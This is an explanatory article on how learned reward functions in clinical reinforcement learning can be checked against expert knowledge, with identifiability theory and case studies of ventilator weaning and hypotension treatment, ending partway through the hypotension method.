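# Validating learned reward functions against domain-expert knowledge

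## What a learned reward function is and why an expert's check is hard to interpret

A reward function assigns a number, called a reward, to each state, action or whole course of events. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, engineers build systems to collect as much reward as possible over time, so they use the reward function to specify what a system is for. They can write the function by hand or infer it from data, such as doctors' treatment records or experts' choices between options. A reward function inferred from data is called a learned reward function.

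Researchers fit a learned reward function to data instead of writing it by hand, so nobody can vouch for its contents in advance. To check it, they usually turn to experts in the field. They show the function to a specialist, count how often a system built on it does what doctors did, or test whether it ranks cases as experts do. Agreement is weaker evidence for the function when other reward functions would have agreed equally well, and there can be many of them. Some of the reasons are mathematical and hold for any data.

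### One patient in intensive care

Suppose a patient arrives in intensive care with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and their blood pressure keeps falling. The *state* at any hour is what the record holds about the patient at that time: blood pressure, heart rate, laboratory results and the drugs already running. The *action* is what the doctor does next, such as giving fluid, starting a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels) or waiting. The *transition probability* is the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. A *policy* is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, or how often to take each one. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions, from admission to discharge or death.

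The reward function scores the steps of the trajectory. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes a hand-written reward function from sepsis research that gives +100 at the end of the stay if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9 the +100 for survival counts as about 35 when evaluating a decision ten steps earlier. The best policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

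A reward that arrives once per hospital stay is hard to learn from, and it leaves out secondary aims such as a short stay, so designers add intermediate rewards. Riachi and colleagues describe a sepsis project in which Raghu and colleagues penalised both high values of the SOFA score, a standard clinical measure of organ failure, and increases in it. A doctor reading that reward function would be unlikely to object, but the resulting policy recommended less aggressive treatment for patients with severe sepsis. Raghu's team attributed this to the small number of severe cases in the data. Gottesman and colleagues attributed it to the pattern of treatment in the records, where very sick patients received aggressive treatment and scored badly because they were very sick. The records held no comparable patients whom doctors had left untreated, so the system could not learn that withholding treatment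 might be worse, and a specialist could not have seen this problem from the reward function alone.

### Learning from behaviour and learning from comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function and looks for the best policy. IRL takes recorded actions and looks for a reward function that would make them the best thing to do, or nearly so. Doctors are not perfectly consistent, so the method needs an assumption about how their actions relate to their aims. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model and find three in common use. The simplest, optimality, has the expert always choose an optimal action. Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes:

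P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the discounted total reward that the doctor can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The sum runs over every available action b, and β sets how closely the doctor's choices follow Q. An action's likelihood rises exponentially with its Q, so with β = 1, an action whose Q is higher by 1 is chosen 2.7 times as often as the alternative, and one whose Q is higher by 3 is chosen 20 times as often. The remaining model, maximal causal entropy, assumes that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping choices varied, and it leads to a formula of the same form. Given a behavioural model, a typical program searches for the reward function that makes the recorded actions most probable.

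Preference learning starts from judgements. An expert sees two options, say two molecules or two courses of treatment, and picks the better one. The usual link between the choice and the reward is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r(A) is the reward of option A. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the model means choosing values of r that make the expert's recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences matter in this formula, so adding 10 to every option's reward changes nothing. The size of the learned numbers also depends on the expert's consistency as well as on the strength of the preferences: a model fitted to someone who often contradicts himself will show small differences even between options he cares about.

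### The checks in use, and what chance does to them

Researchers compare a learned reward function with expert knowledge in roughly six ways.

- A specialist reads the function, or a table or plot of it, and judges whether it looks sensible (face validity).
- Researchers build a policy on the learned reward and count the share of recorded decisions in which it picks the action the expert took (action matching).
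- Experts rank or rate a set of cases, and researchers measure how closely the learned reward orders or scores the same cases.
- In a simulation, researchers write a reward function themselves, generate behaviour from it and see whether the method recovers it.
- Researchers correlate the learned reward with results such as survival (outcome association).
- For a negative control, they repeat the analysis after removing the real signal, for instance with shuffled labels or with a neural network whose weights are random, and see what the method reports when there is nothing to find.

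Raw percentages of agreement mislead when one answer dominates. Suppose doctors have a vasopressor running in 75% of hours and a learned policy recommends one in 70%. If the two had nothing to do with each other, both would say yes in 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of hours and both would say no in 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%, so chance alone yields 60% agreement. Cohen's kappa subtracts that part:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

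If observed agreement is 80% and chance agreement is 60%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The correction for chance can be large. If doctors leave treatment unchanged in 90% of hours, a policy that never recommends a change matches them 90% of the time but has a kappa of zero.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but two quite different reward functions can still produce the same policy and therefore have the same kappa.

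### Why the data do not single out one reward function

A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would leave only one candidate. Reward functions are rarely identifiable in IRL. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions the extreme case of a reward function that gives the same number everywhere. It makes every action optimal, so it is compatible with anything an optimal expert might do. Data from more patients would not resolve this kind of ambiguity, because it would remain even if the researcher knew the expert's policy perfectly.

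Ruling out constant rewards still leaves a large family. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a change to a reward function that never alters the best policy, now known as potential shaping:

R' = R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, s' is the next state, and Φ, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. The change adds γΦ(s') to the reward when the system enters s' and subtracts Φ(s') one step later. Because the later amount is discounted by the factor γ, the two cancel exactly.

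The result can look strange. Suppose a patient has two possible states, "stable" and "low pressure". Let R be 1 for each step that begins in "stable" and 0 for each that begins in "low pressure". Let γ = 0.9, Φ(stable) = 0 and Φ(low) = 5.

| Step | R | R' |
|---|---|---|
| stable → stable | 1 | 1 |
| stable → low | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 5.5 |
| low → stable | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 |
| low → low | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |

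An intensive-care doctor who reads the right-hand column sees 5.5 points for letting a stable patient's pressure collapse and a fine of 5 points for the rescue. He would throw it out. Yet R' ranks all policies just as R does. A patient who stays stable for good earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 under both. A patient who starts stable and then swings between the two states at every step earns 5.26 under R. Under R' each round trip brings 5.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 1, and the total is again 5.26. For a patient who starts with low pressure, every policy loses exactly 5 points: immediate and lasting rescue drops from 9 to 4, permanent neglect from 0 to −5, and the gap of 9 between them stays. Along any trajectory the advances and repayments cancel until only −Φ(starting state) remains, and no policy can change where the patient started. (For a stay that ends, the cancellation is complete only if the potential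 is zero at discharge and at death.)

So an expert may reject a reward function that leads to the same treatment decisions as one he accepts. The leftover term also distorts outcome association. Over a whole stay, the total under R' is 5 points lower than under R for every patient who arrives with low pressure. These patients are presumably more likely to die, so R' may well correlate more strongly with survival than R does, even though both functions lead to the same treatment for every patient.

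Shaping has legitimate uses. Riachi and colleagues suggest using an estimate of the patient's risk of death as a potential, which would guide a system earlier than a reward given only at the end of the stay, without changing the best policy. They add that potential-based shaping is the only form of added reward guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the designer knows nothing more about the transition probabilities. The intermediate rewards in the sepsis work they review, some based on severity measures and some on a mortality predictor, did not have this form and so lacked the guarantee.

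Cao and colleagues measure how much freedom is left for an expert who follows the entropy model. With n states and k actions there are n × k reward values to find. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and so n values stay free. In a model with 100 states and 5 actions the records fix 400 quantities out of 500. The theorem behind the count says that for any function v over the states, the reward

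f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')]

makes the observed policy π the expert's best one, with v as its long-run value. (λ is the weight on varied choices, and E is the average over next states.) Setting v to zero is instructive. The reward is then λ log π(a | s), the logarithm of how often doctors take each action, and it fits perfectly. A specialist who inspected it would find it familiar, and would only be recognising his colleagues' habits. The case is not far-fetched, since Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods tacitly treat the expert as someone who looks no further than the present step.

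A program must still output one reward function, so it chooses by a built-in rule, such as preferring a wide margin between the expert's policy and the alternatives. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) reviews a range of such rules and notes that none guarantees the true reward function. The function a specialist reviews therefore partly reflects the rule used to choose it.

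Any reward function in the family will do for imitating the doctors on the same ward, but learning what the doctors are after, or how they would act if a new drug changed the odds, requires the right one. Data from a second setting can identify it. Cao and colleagues prove that observing experts with the same aims under two different discount factors, or under sufficiently different transition probabilities, determines the reward up to an added constant. Rolland and colleagues express "sufficiently different" as a condition on the rank of a matrix, which a researcher can compute. Both results assume that the two sets of experts share one reward function, a premise that can fail in medicine, where two hospitals may differ in both their patients and their aims.

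### What each model of the expert leaves open

Two reward functions can look different and still rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this happens exactly when one function can be turned into the other by a combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number and S'-redistribution. S'-redistribution moves reward between possible next states without changing the expected reward. For example, if a drug restores blood pressure half the time, giving 1 point for either outcome has the same expected reward as giving 2 points for success and 0 for failure.

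Skalse and Abate (2024) work out which of these changes are undetectable under each behavioural model. If the expert follows either the Boltzmann model or the entropy model, unlimited data determine the reward up to shaping and redistribution. Neither operation changes the order of policies, so Skalse and Abate call this ambiguity unproblematic, provided that the expert's behaviour really fits the model and the learned reward is used in the environment it came from.

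The optimality model leaves more of the reward undetermined. Records of a perfect expert show which actions are best but not how the others compare, so a learned reward can have the right best policy and still rank a harmless second choice below a disastrous one. This can happen in any environment larger than one state with two actions. A policy that matches all of the doctors' actions would not reveal this error.

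The condition about the environment is strict. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for two that rank all policies the same way, to 1, for a reward function and its exact opposite. They prove that if the transition probabilities differ at all between the environment where the reward function is learned and the one where it is used, reward functions that fit an expert's behaviour equally well can be as far as 1 apart in the new environment. So whatever the true reward function is, some equally good fit is very different from it there. The same holds for any difference in the discount factor, as long as actions affect what happens next.

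In the two-state patient example, suppose treatment determines the next state with certainty, and a hospital uses R' in a system that discounts at 0.7, where the original expert discounted at 0.9. Keeping the patient stable is now worth 1 / (1 − 0.7) = 3.3. Letting the pressure fall and leaving it low is worth 5.5 − 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.3 = 4.3, so the system would let it fall. The same reversal can happen with closer discount factors if the potential is larger. With Φ(low) = 100 instead of 5, it happens at 0.89. Under these conditions, the doctor who rejected R' was right. Reading a reward function step by step is a poor test of whether it fits the expert's present behaviour, but it can catch candidates that would go badly wrong once circumstances change.

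### When the model of the expert is wrong

No doctor's choices follow the Boltzmann model exactly. The models here assume that people discount the future exponentially, which they don't appear to do. People also give losses more weight than gains, which none of the three models allows for. Skalse and Abate study how far behavior can depart from a model's assumptions before a method that relies on them draws wrong conclusions about the reward.

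An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality will find the best policy if the expert's most frequent choice in each state is truly optimal, regardless of how the expert's errors are distributed. This condition is critical in practice. If the customary treatment is a shared mistake, the analyst can infer a reward that favors the mistake, and that reward will still score well on action matching. Recovering the correct order of all policies requires more, because the expert must be Boltzmann-rational in every respect except the value of β. The entropy model similarly allows only its own parameter to be wrong, and the optimality model requires its assumptions to hold exactly.

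Errors in the discount factor γ or the transition probabilities are worse. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in either, however small, removes the guarantee that the learned reward lies within 0.5 of the true one, a distance at which the two have almost nothing in common. They find the discount factor result surprising because researchers tend to choose γ somewhat arbitrarily and can seldom tell afterwards which value an expert's behaviour implied. In a hospital, the transition probabilities are also estimated from a finite set of records.

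Finite records add a further difficulty, because the analyst has to estimate the doctors' policy from a sample of their choices. Under the Boltzmann and entropy models, opposite reward functions can produce policies that are arbitrarily close. In the simplest case, one expert leans very slightly towards a treatment and another leans very slightly away from it. Both choose almost at random, so a small sampling error is enough to mistake one for the other. Skalse and Abate show that requiring rewards of a certain minimum size does not exclude such cases, since shaping can make a faint preference look arbitrarily large.

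These worst-case theorems rule out any guarantee of a small error, but they don't show that errors are usually large. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which Chan, Critch and Dragan found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the models improve. Learning the behavioural model from the same records as the reward doesn't easily solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that this approach always admits degenerate solutions, even for a learner that prefers simple explanations.

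One of the six checks, testing a method on simulated experts, is especially hard to interpret. Researchers commonly generate the simulated behaviour from the same behavioural model, discount factor and transition probabilities that the method assumes. Success then shows that the program works as designed, but gives no information about doctors, whose behaviour may not fit those assumptions.

### Restricting the reward to states

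A common response is to let the reward depend only on the state, not on the action or the next state. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, a 2022 paper on IRL algorithms, gives the usual reason: such a reward is more likely to help predict what the expert would do under different dynamics. A specialist can also read it as a list of states with a number beside each.

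Restricting the reward to depend on states alone excludes R' from the example, because R' gives different rewards for steps that begin in the same state. If the expert's true reward does depend on states alone, then under the entropy model the records of a single expert can determine it up to an added constant. This requires the available actions to differ enough in where they lead, a condition that Rolland and colleagues take from Cao and colleagues. The two-state patient meets it as long as a vasopressor changes the odds for the next hour in at least one of the two states. The doctors' choices then determine how much more they value "stable" than "low pressure".

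Restricting a reward to depend on the state and action, but not on the next state, removes redistribution as a separate source of ambiguity, but shaping remains, averaged over next states. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) show in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that transferring such a reward to a new environment requires knowing it up to a constant, not just up to shaping.

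Restricting the reward to states helps only if the true reward depends on states alone. Doctors also care about the actions they take, since vasopressors have side effects and invasive treatment is a burden. If doctors hold back a drug for such reasons, a state-only model can explain their reluctance only through the values it assigns to states. A mildly low blood pressure that they leave untreated because the drug is unpleasant will look like one they are content with. Skalse and Abate point out more generally that limiting the form of the reward removes ambiguity only when the true reward also has that form, and they judge that such limits leave their conclusions about wrong models of the expert mostly unchanged.

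A wrong discount factor still distorts the result, and the formula of Cao and colleagues shows in which direction. If the doctors discount at γ and the analyst assumes g, the best-fitting state-only reward is, up to a constant,

R(s) + (γ/g − 1) v(s)

where v(s) is the long-run value of the state. With γ = 0.95 and g = 0.9 the second term is about 6% of v, and v can be up to twenty times as large as the reward for a single step. States that doctors value only because they lead somewhere good then appear to be good in themselves. A specialist is unlikely to notice, since the states in question are ones he too is glad to see.

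Some entries in the table stay undetermined whatever the analyst assumes. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes a variable that changes independently of the expert's actions and the rest of the state, the reward cannot be identified from any number of experts. A patient's sex is such a variable, and so is age over a few days in hospital. An analyst can learn from records that doctors treat older patients differently, but not whether doctors attach a higher or lower reward to a patient's being old, because their choices don't affect a patient's age. If a learned table gives a lower number to patients over 80 than to younger patients in the same condition, the difference came from the program's tie-breaking rule, even if a specialist finds it plausible.

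## Ventilator weaning: two different reward functions with the same agreement with doctors

Patients who cannot breathe unaided may spend days on a mechanical ventilator, with a tube in the windpipe and a sedative to help them tolerate it. Weaning is the process of getting them off the ventilator. Prolonged ventilation raises the risk of pneumonia and delirium, but a doctor who removes the tube too early may have to put it back, which distresses the patient and lengthens the stay. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*, Prasad, Cheng and colleagues (2017) wrote a reward function for these decisions by hand, based on extubation (tube removal) guidelines from the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. Their results depended heavily on the relative weights of the reward function's components, and they suggested IRL as a more principled way to set those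 weights.

Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, kept the reward components, inferred their weights from treatment records, and read the result as a measure of what doctors care about. But the learned weights matched doctors' decisions barely better than seven equal weights did.

### Seven components from a hospital guideline

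The records come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at one American hospital. Yu and colleagues excluded patients who spent less than 24 hours on a ventilator or died in hospital, and kept 707 admissions in which doctors used the sedative propofol. They fitted their models on 566 admissions and held out 141 for testing. They divided each stay into ten-minute steps and described the patient at each step by 13 variables, including heart rate, age, weight and whether the patient was on the ventilator. Each of the eight possible actions combines ventilator on or off with one of four propofol levels.

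Under the guideline, a patient is ready for extubation when they have a respiratory rate of at most 30, a heart rate of at most 130 and an arterial pH of at least 7.3. The guideline also sets three oxygenation criteria: blood oxygen saturation of at least 88%, inspired oxygen of at most 50%, and a limit on PEEP, the pressure the ventilator maintains in the lungs between breaths. The reward at each step is a weighted sum of seven components based on these limits.

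| Weight | Component | Equal | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Reward for heart rate, respiratory rate and pH within range | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| C2 | Penalty when one of these changes by more than 20% in a step | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| C3 | Reward for coming off the ventilator | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| C4 | Reward for each further step off it | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| C5 | Penalty for each unmet oxygenation criterion while off it | 0.14 | 0.08 |
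| C6 | Each further step on the ventilator | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C7 | Penalty for going back on it | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The table gives no direction for C6 because the paper is inconsistent. Yu and colleagues describe this component as a cost, but their printed formula adds it to the reward, and they restrict all weights to between 0 and 1, so a negative weight cannot reverse its sign.

### Fitting the weights to doctors' decisions

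Yu and colleagues first tried apprenticeship learning. This method adds up each component over a stay, compares the doctors' average totals with those of a trial policy, and adjusts the weights until the two agree. It never converged, which they attributed to the totals' dependence on the length of the stay and the number of intubations. Both vary with the patient's circumstances, the shortage of beds and the doctor's style, so the totals did not separate good treatment from bad.

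They then used Bayesian IRL, which judges decisions one at a time. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Propose a set of weights close to the current one, and rescale it to sum to 1.
2. Estimate Q, the long-run value of each action in each state, under those weights. The program starts from the immediate reward, then repeatedly adds the discounted value of the best next action and refits a set of decision trees to the result.
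3. Use the Boltzmann formula to calculate how probable the doctors' recorded actions would be if they were maximising that reward.
4. Move to the new weights if they make the actions more probable, and occasionally even if they do not, so that the search does not get stuck.

Yu and colleagues started by treating all weights as equally plausible, so the data and the form of the reward function determine the outcome. In principle, the procedure yields a distribution over weights, which would show how tightly the records constrain each one, but they report only the values at which the weights settled.

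### Nearly identical agreement from different weights

They compared the resulting policy with four others, one using equal weights and three using random weights. The table shows the share of test decisions in which each policy matched the doctors' choice.

| Weights | Ventilator | Sedation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 99.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |
| Equal | 99.6% | 53.9% | 53.5% |
| Random 1 | 45.7% | 51.0% | 23.5% |
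| Random 2 | 35.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Random 3 | 34.9% | 54.1% | 17.2% |

The learned weights beat the equal ones by 0.4 percentage points. That is about 600 of the roughly 150,000 test steps, or 100 hours, while the average test patient contributes 177 hours. The gap could come from how well the policies suited one or two patients.

Yu and colleagues remark that the two sets of weights are surprisingly different given the similar performance, but conclude that doctors prioritize stable vital signs (C1) and limiting time on the ventilator (C6) over the other factors. The comparison doesn't support this conclusion. Equal weights on all seven components fit the doctors' records almost as well, so the weights can't be determined from the records.

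Even if the data had determined the weights uniquely, they would be hard to read as priorities because they multiply quantities of very different sizes. C6 counts at every step on the ventilator, whereas C7 counts only when a patient is reintubated. Taken literally, the learned weights mean that doctors consider reintubation one-fourteenth as bad as ten more minutes of ventilation. But Prasad and colleagues say physicians often delay extubation because a failed attempt does so much harm.

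The C1 component has its own scaling problem. Its formula uses an S-shaped curve that rises over a few units of any measurement. A heart rate that climbs from 100 to 150 lowers the component by 1. If the formula takes raw measurements, as printed, and the upper limit for pH is 7.45, a fall in pH from a healthy 7.4 to a dangerous 7.0 lowers it by only about 0.001. A high C1 therefore rewards steady heart rate and breathing but gives almost no weight to blood acidity, which is also on the guideline's list.

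Whether C6 is a penalty or a reward matters most, because C6 has the largest learned weight. A specialist could believe either that doctors are eager to get patients off the ventilator, as a penalty would imply, or that they are content to leave them on, as a reward would imply.

### Feature importances that did not come from doctors

Yu and colleagues also measured how much each patient variable influenced each policy. Age, heart rate and respiratory rate had the most influence under the learned weights, which Yu and colleagues took as a sign that clinicians pay more attention to physiological stability than to oxygenation. But the same three variables had the most influence under equal weights, which were not learned from doctors. Both policies use the same patient records, seven components and tree-fitting program, and these can produce the pattern without any information about doctors'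 priorities.

Age ranked first under both sets of weights, though none of the components include it. Yu and colleagues explain that age is closely tied to a patient's ability to recover. They may be right, but age also stays constant throughout a stay, and with only 566 training admissions it can help a program tell patients apart. The weights do affect the ranking somewhat, since inspired oxygen ranked first under all three random weightings. Yu and colleagues discount the policies from those weightings, whose learning was slow and unstable.

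Prasad and colleagues had found nearly the opposite order with the same components and weights set by hand. Arterial oxygen pressure, pH, inspired oxygen, oxygen flow and PEEP ranked highest, and heart rate and respiratory rate mattered little. They too described the result as expected, because three of the five highest-ranked variables appear in the guideline. There are good clinical reasons for both rankings, so the plausibility of either is weak evidence for it.

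### What a 99.7% match on ventilation measures

The learned policy's agreement with doctors on ventilation, which looks like the study's strongest result, may be high because doctors seldom change a patient's ventilator status. The average test stay has about 1,065 ten-minute steps. If a patient goes on the ventilator once and comes off once during a stay of that length, a rule that never changes the ventilator status will agree with the doctors in 99.8% of steps. With three changes, it will agree in 99.7%. The learned policy could follow such a rule because the state includes the current ventilator status. The policy disagreed with doctors in about 450 test steps, or three per patient, which is roughly the number expected if it missed every change. Yu and colleagues do not report where the disagreements fell, so the agreement rate does not show whether the policy can identify when a patient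 is ready for extubation.

Kappa would not reveal the problem, because it does not correct for the fact that each action tends to repeat the last one. If patients were on the ventilator half the time, chance agreement would be 50% and a 99.7% match would give a kappa of 0.99. A more informative test would measure agreement only in the hours around each extubation. The rule of never changing anything would also have had higher raw agreement than the policies of Prasad and colleagues, which matched doctors' ventilation decisions in about 85% of steps.

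Choosing at random among the four sedation levels would match doctors 25% of the time. Prasad and colleagues used this baseline when they judged one of their policies, which matched 28% of the time, to be barely better than chance. Always recommending the level doctors chose most often is a stricter baseline. If doctors chose one propofol level in 54% of steps, a policy that recommended it to everyone would match them as often as the learned policy did. Yu and colleagues do not report how often doctors chose each level, so readers cannot rule this out.

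Other studies include simple policies for comparison. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) built a sepsis policy that takes the physicians' most common action in each state. No fixed rule based on the same states can agree with the physicians more often, yet this policy matched the entire course of treatment for only 167 of 3,855 test patients, most of whom had short stays. *DeepEN* (2025), a study of tube feeding in intensive care, compares its policy with random dosing and with behaviour cloning, in which a program learns to copy doctors' actions without inferring any reward. *Deformed Q-learning for High-Dimensional Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) includes fixed policies based on the four most frequent actions, and it does not use agreement with clinicians to rank policies by value.

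### Did learning at least beat random weights?

The choice of weights clearly mattered, which is the best defence of the 2019 study. The random weightings matched 14% to 24% of joint decisions, while the learned weights matched 53.9%, even though the search started with every weight at zero. The records therefore contain some information about the weights, and the method used it to avoid bad ones.

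Nearly all of the difference comes from ventilation, however. The third random weighting matched 54.1% of sedation decisions, within 0.1 points of the learned weights. On ventilation, all three random weightings matched the doctors less often than a coin toss would. A likely reason is that each gives C4, the reward for being off the ventilator, about two to five times the weight of C6. If C6 is a reward, as in the printed formula, a system that maximises such a sum would tend to take patients off at once, and would then disagree with the doctors for as long as they kept the patient on. This explanation is incomplete, because on the same reading the learned weights would favour putting patients back on the ventilator if the system plans far ahead, and the learned policy can rarely have done that.

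Equal weights avoid the problem without any learning. With the signs as printed, a step on the ventilator earns 1/7, a step off it earns 1/7 minus 1/7 for each unmet oxygenation criterion, and going back on loses 1/7. These rewards mostly favour leaving the ventilator as it is, which doctors do in nearly every ten-minute step. Much of the agreement therefore came from the choice of components. Clinicians had supplied the limits, and engineers had decided which events to reward or penalise. IRL could change only the relative weights, so a match with doctors is mainly evidence for the design.

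### The assumption that the doctors were right

Yu and colleagues describe their training data as presumably optimal treatment, but they split the held-out test patients by how well treatment had gone. They labelled a case "expert" if the patient needed one intubation and passed the breathing tests that precede extubation, and "non-expert" otherwise. The learned policy was supposed to capture expert aims, but it matched doctors' sedation decisions least often in the expert cases, at 44.5% of steps. Agreement was 48.5% for single intubations with a failed test and 63.4% for multiple intubations, the group whose care the policy's designers rated worst.

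Their explanation is that non-experts' reward functions lie far from the true one, and that this larger bias makes it easier for IRL to explore the range of possible rewards. But the equal-weights policy, which involved no IRL, shows the same pattern, at 44.4%, 48.4% and 62.8%. Yu, Ren and Dong (2020), in *Supervised-actor-critic reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, later used two other algorithms without IRL on data prepared in the same way. Both matched doctors' sedation decisions better for multiple intubations than for expert cases, with 47% against 37% for one algorithm and 41% against 34% for the other. The gap probably comes from differences between the patients. Those who need several intubations may, for instance, spend long periods on an unchanging dose. The labels also depend on outcomes, so a skilled doctor with a very sick patient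 can easily be labelled a non-expert.

The overall sedation match of 54.2% must be an average of the three group figures, weighted by each group's number of steps. Patients with multiple intubations must therefore account for between 38% and 51% of the test steps. If the training data are similar, the method assumed that a large amount of care was expert when its own designers would have labelled that care non-expert.

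In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that recorded treatment is optimal. They studied 12,305 patients with sepsis and 1,601 with diabetes. Working with clinicians, they wrote rules that mark a decision as "nonoptimal" based on what happened next. One sepsis rule applies this label if organ failure and blood lactate both worsen, lactate is at least 4, and blood pressure is outside a set range. Because this rule can mark even the best available treatment as nonoptimal if the patient was going to deteriorate anyway, a second rule compares each result with the average for similar patients.

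Perera and colleagues then train one policy to copy the nonoptimal decisions and another to copy the remaining ones while avoiding the nonoptimal kind. They mix the actions of these two policies, in equal parts for sepsis, to get a third, "suboptimal" policy. They apply all three to a separate set of patient records and fit a reward function that ranks the resulting trajectories in the intended order, using a Bradley–Terry formula. They then train a final policy to maximise this reward. Its estimated mortality for sepsis is 11.9%, against 14.8% for the best competing method and 21.4% for the clinicians. This estimate is based on past patient records, and its effective sample is 860 decisions, compared with 37,915 for the clinicians' own policy.

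The clinicians' knowledge now enters through the screening rules, so a check that draws on the same knowledge will again tend to succeed. Perera and colleagues report that survivors collect more of the learned reward than patients who died. They did not train the reward on mortality, but the rules penalise rising organ failure and lactate, which are signs of approaching death. Perera and colleagues also show that mortality is lowest where the doctor's dose equals the recommended one and rises on either side. Gottesman and colleagues had obtained similar curves for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats. Doctors give larger doses to the patients most likely to die, and both teams divided doses into quartiles, which makes most recommended doses so small that every policy looks much like no treatment.

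Learning from a ranking also has a theoretical weakness. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, construct datasets that almost determine which reward functions make the best policy optimal, but ranking-based estimators of the Bradley–Terry type remain wrong by a fixed amount on these datasets. Their own method limits how far each demonstrator can fall short of the optimum and keeps every reward function that respects all these limits. It keeps the true reward functions as long as no limit is too strict. They tested it on grid worlds and language models. To use it, a hospital would need a defensible limit for each doctor.

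Apparent mistakes may also come from gaps in the records. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) imagine doctors who always give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the dataset omits blood pressure, ordinary IRL will infer that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were wrong. Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors' decisions were nearly optimal and calculate the smallest patient-specific adjustment to the reward that would make them look that way. A large adjustment is a sign that important information may be missing, but it cannot recover that information.

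Some patients on ventilators have muscles too weak to protect their airway, and Prasad and colleagues note that intensive-care charts do not record this directly. A doctor who keeps a patient on the ventilator for this reason will look in the data as if they are too cautious or place a high value on time on the ventilator.

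## Low blood pressure in intensive care: one specialist reads a learned reward table

Yu and colleagues interpreted their ventilator weights themselves, whereas Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020) showed their learned reward function to a practising intensive care specialist. In *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, they designed the function as a table so that he could read it, and he agreed with most of it.

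His agreement is evidence of face validity, which Eddy, Hollingworth and Caro (2012) list as one of five kinds of validation in *Model transparency and validation*, a set of recommendations for health-care models. They consider the two strongest kinds to be comparing a model's results with real-world results and comparing its predictions with later events.

Doctors treat hypotension (low blood pressure) with vasopressors and intravenous fluid. They have guidelines but no broad consensus on how to apply them. A doctor who is asked for the goal of treatment might say it is to raise the patient's blood pressure, and forget to mention keeping the vasopressor dose low. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez hoped that a reward learned from treatment records would reveal such unstated goals.

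### Turning treatment records into a table

The records come from MIMIC-III, which the ventilator study also used. They cover 16,502 patients over age 15 with 6 to 360 hours of data, divided into half-hour steps. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez fitted their models on 80% of the patients and held out the rest. Each of the 25 possible actions combines one of five vasopressor levels with one of five fluid levels.

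Their method, adversarial IRL, trains a policy that treats simulated patients against a second program called the discriminator. The discriminator takes a single step (a state, an action and the next state) and estimates the probability D that it came from the real doctors. The reward for a step is log D − log(1 − D), so a step with a 90% estimated chance of being real has a reward of 2.2, and one with a 50% chance has a reward of 0. The policy changes to collect more reward, the discriminator trains on the new steps, and the cycle repeats until the discriminator can no longer distinguish the policy's steps from the doctors'.

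The original version needs an environment in which the policy can try any treatment, which no hospital can offer. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez used patient records instead. To simulate a treatment, their program finds the most similar recorded patients who received it and takes the next state from one of them. If there are too few, it widens the search or uses patients who received the closest alternative treatment. The simulated outcomes are least reliable for treatments that doctors rarely gave. To help it stay close to what doctors did, the program starts from an imitation policy, which a separate program has already trained to copy doctors' actions.

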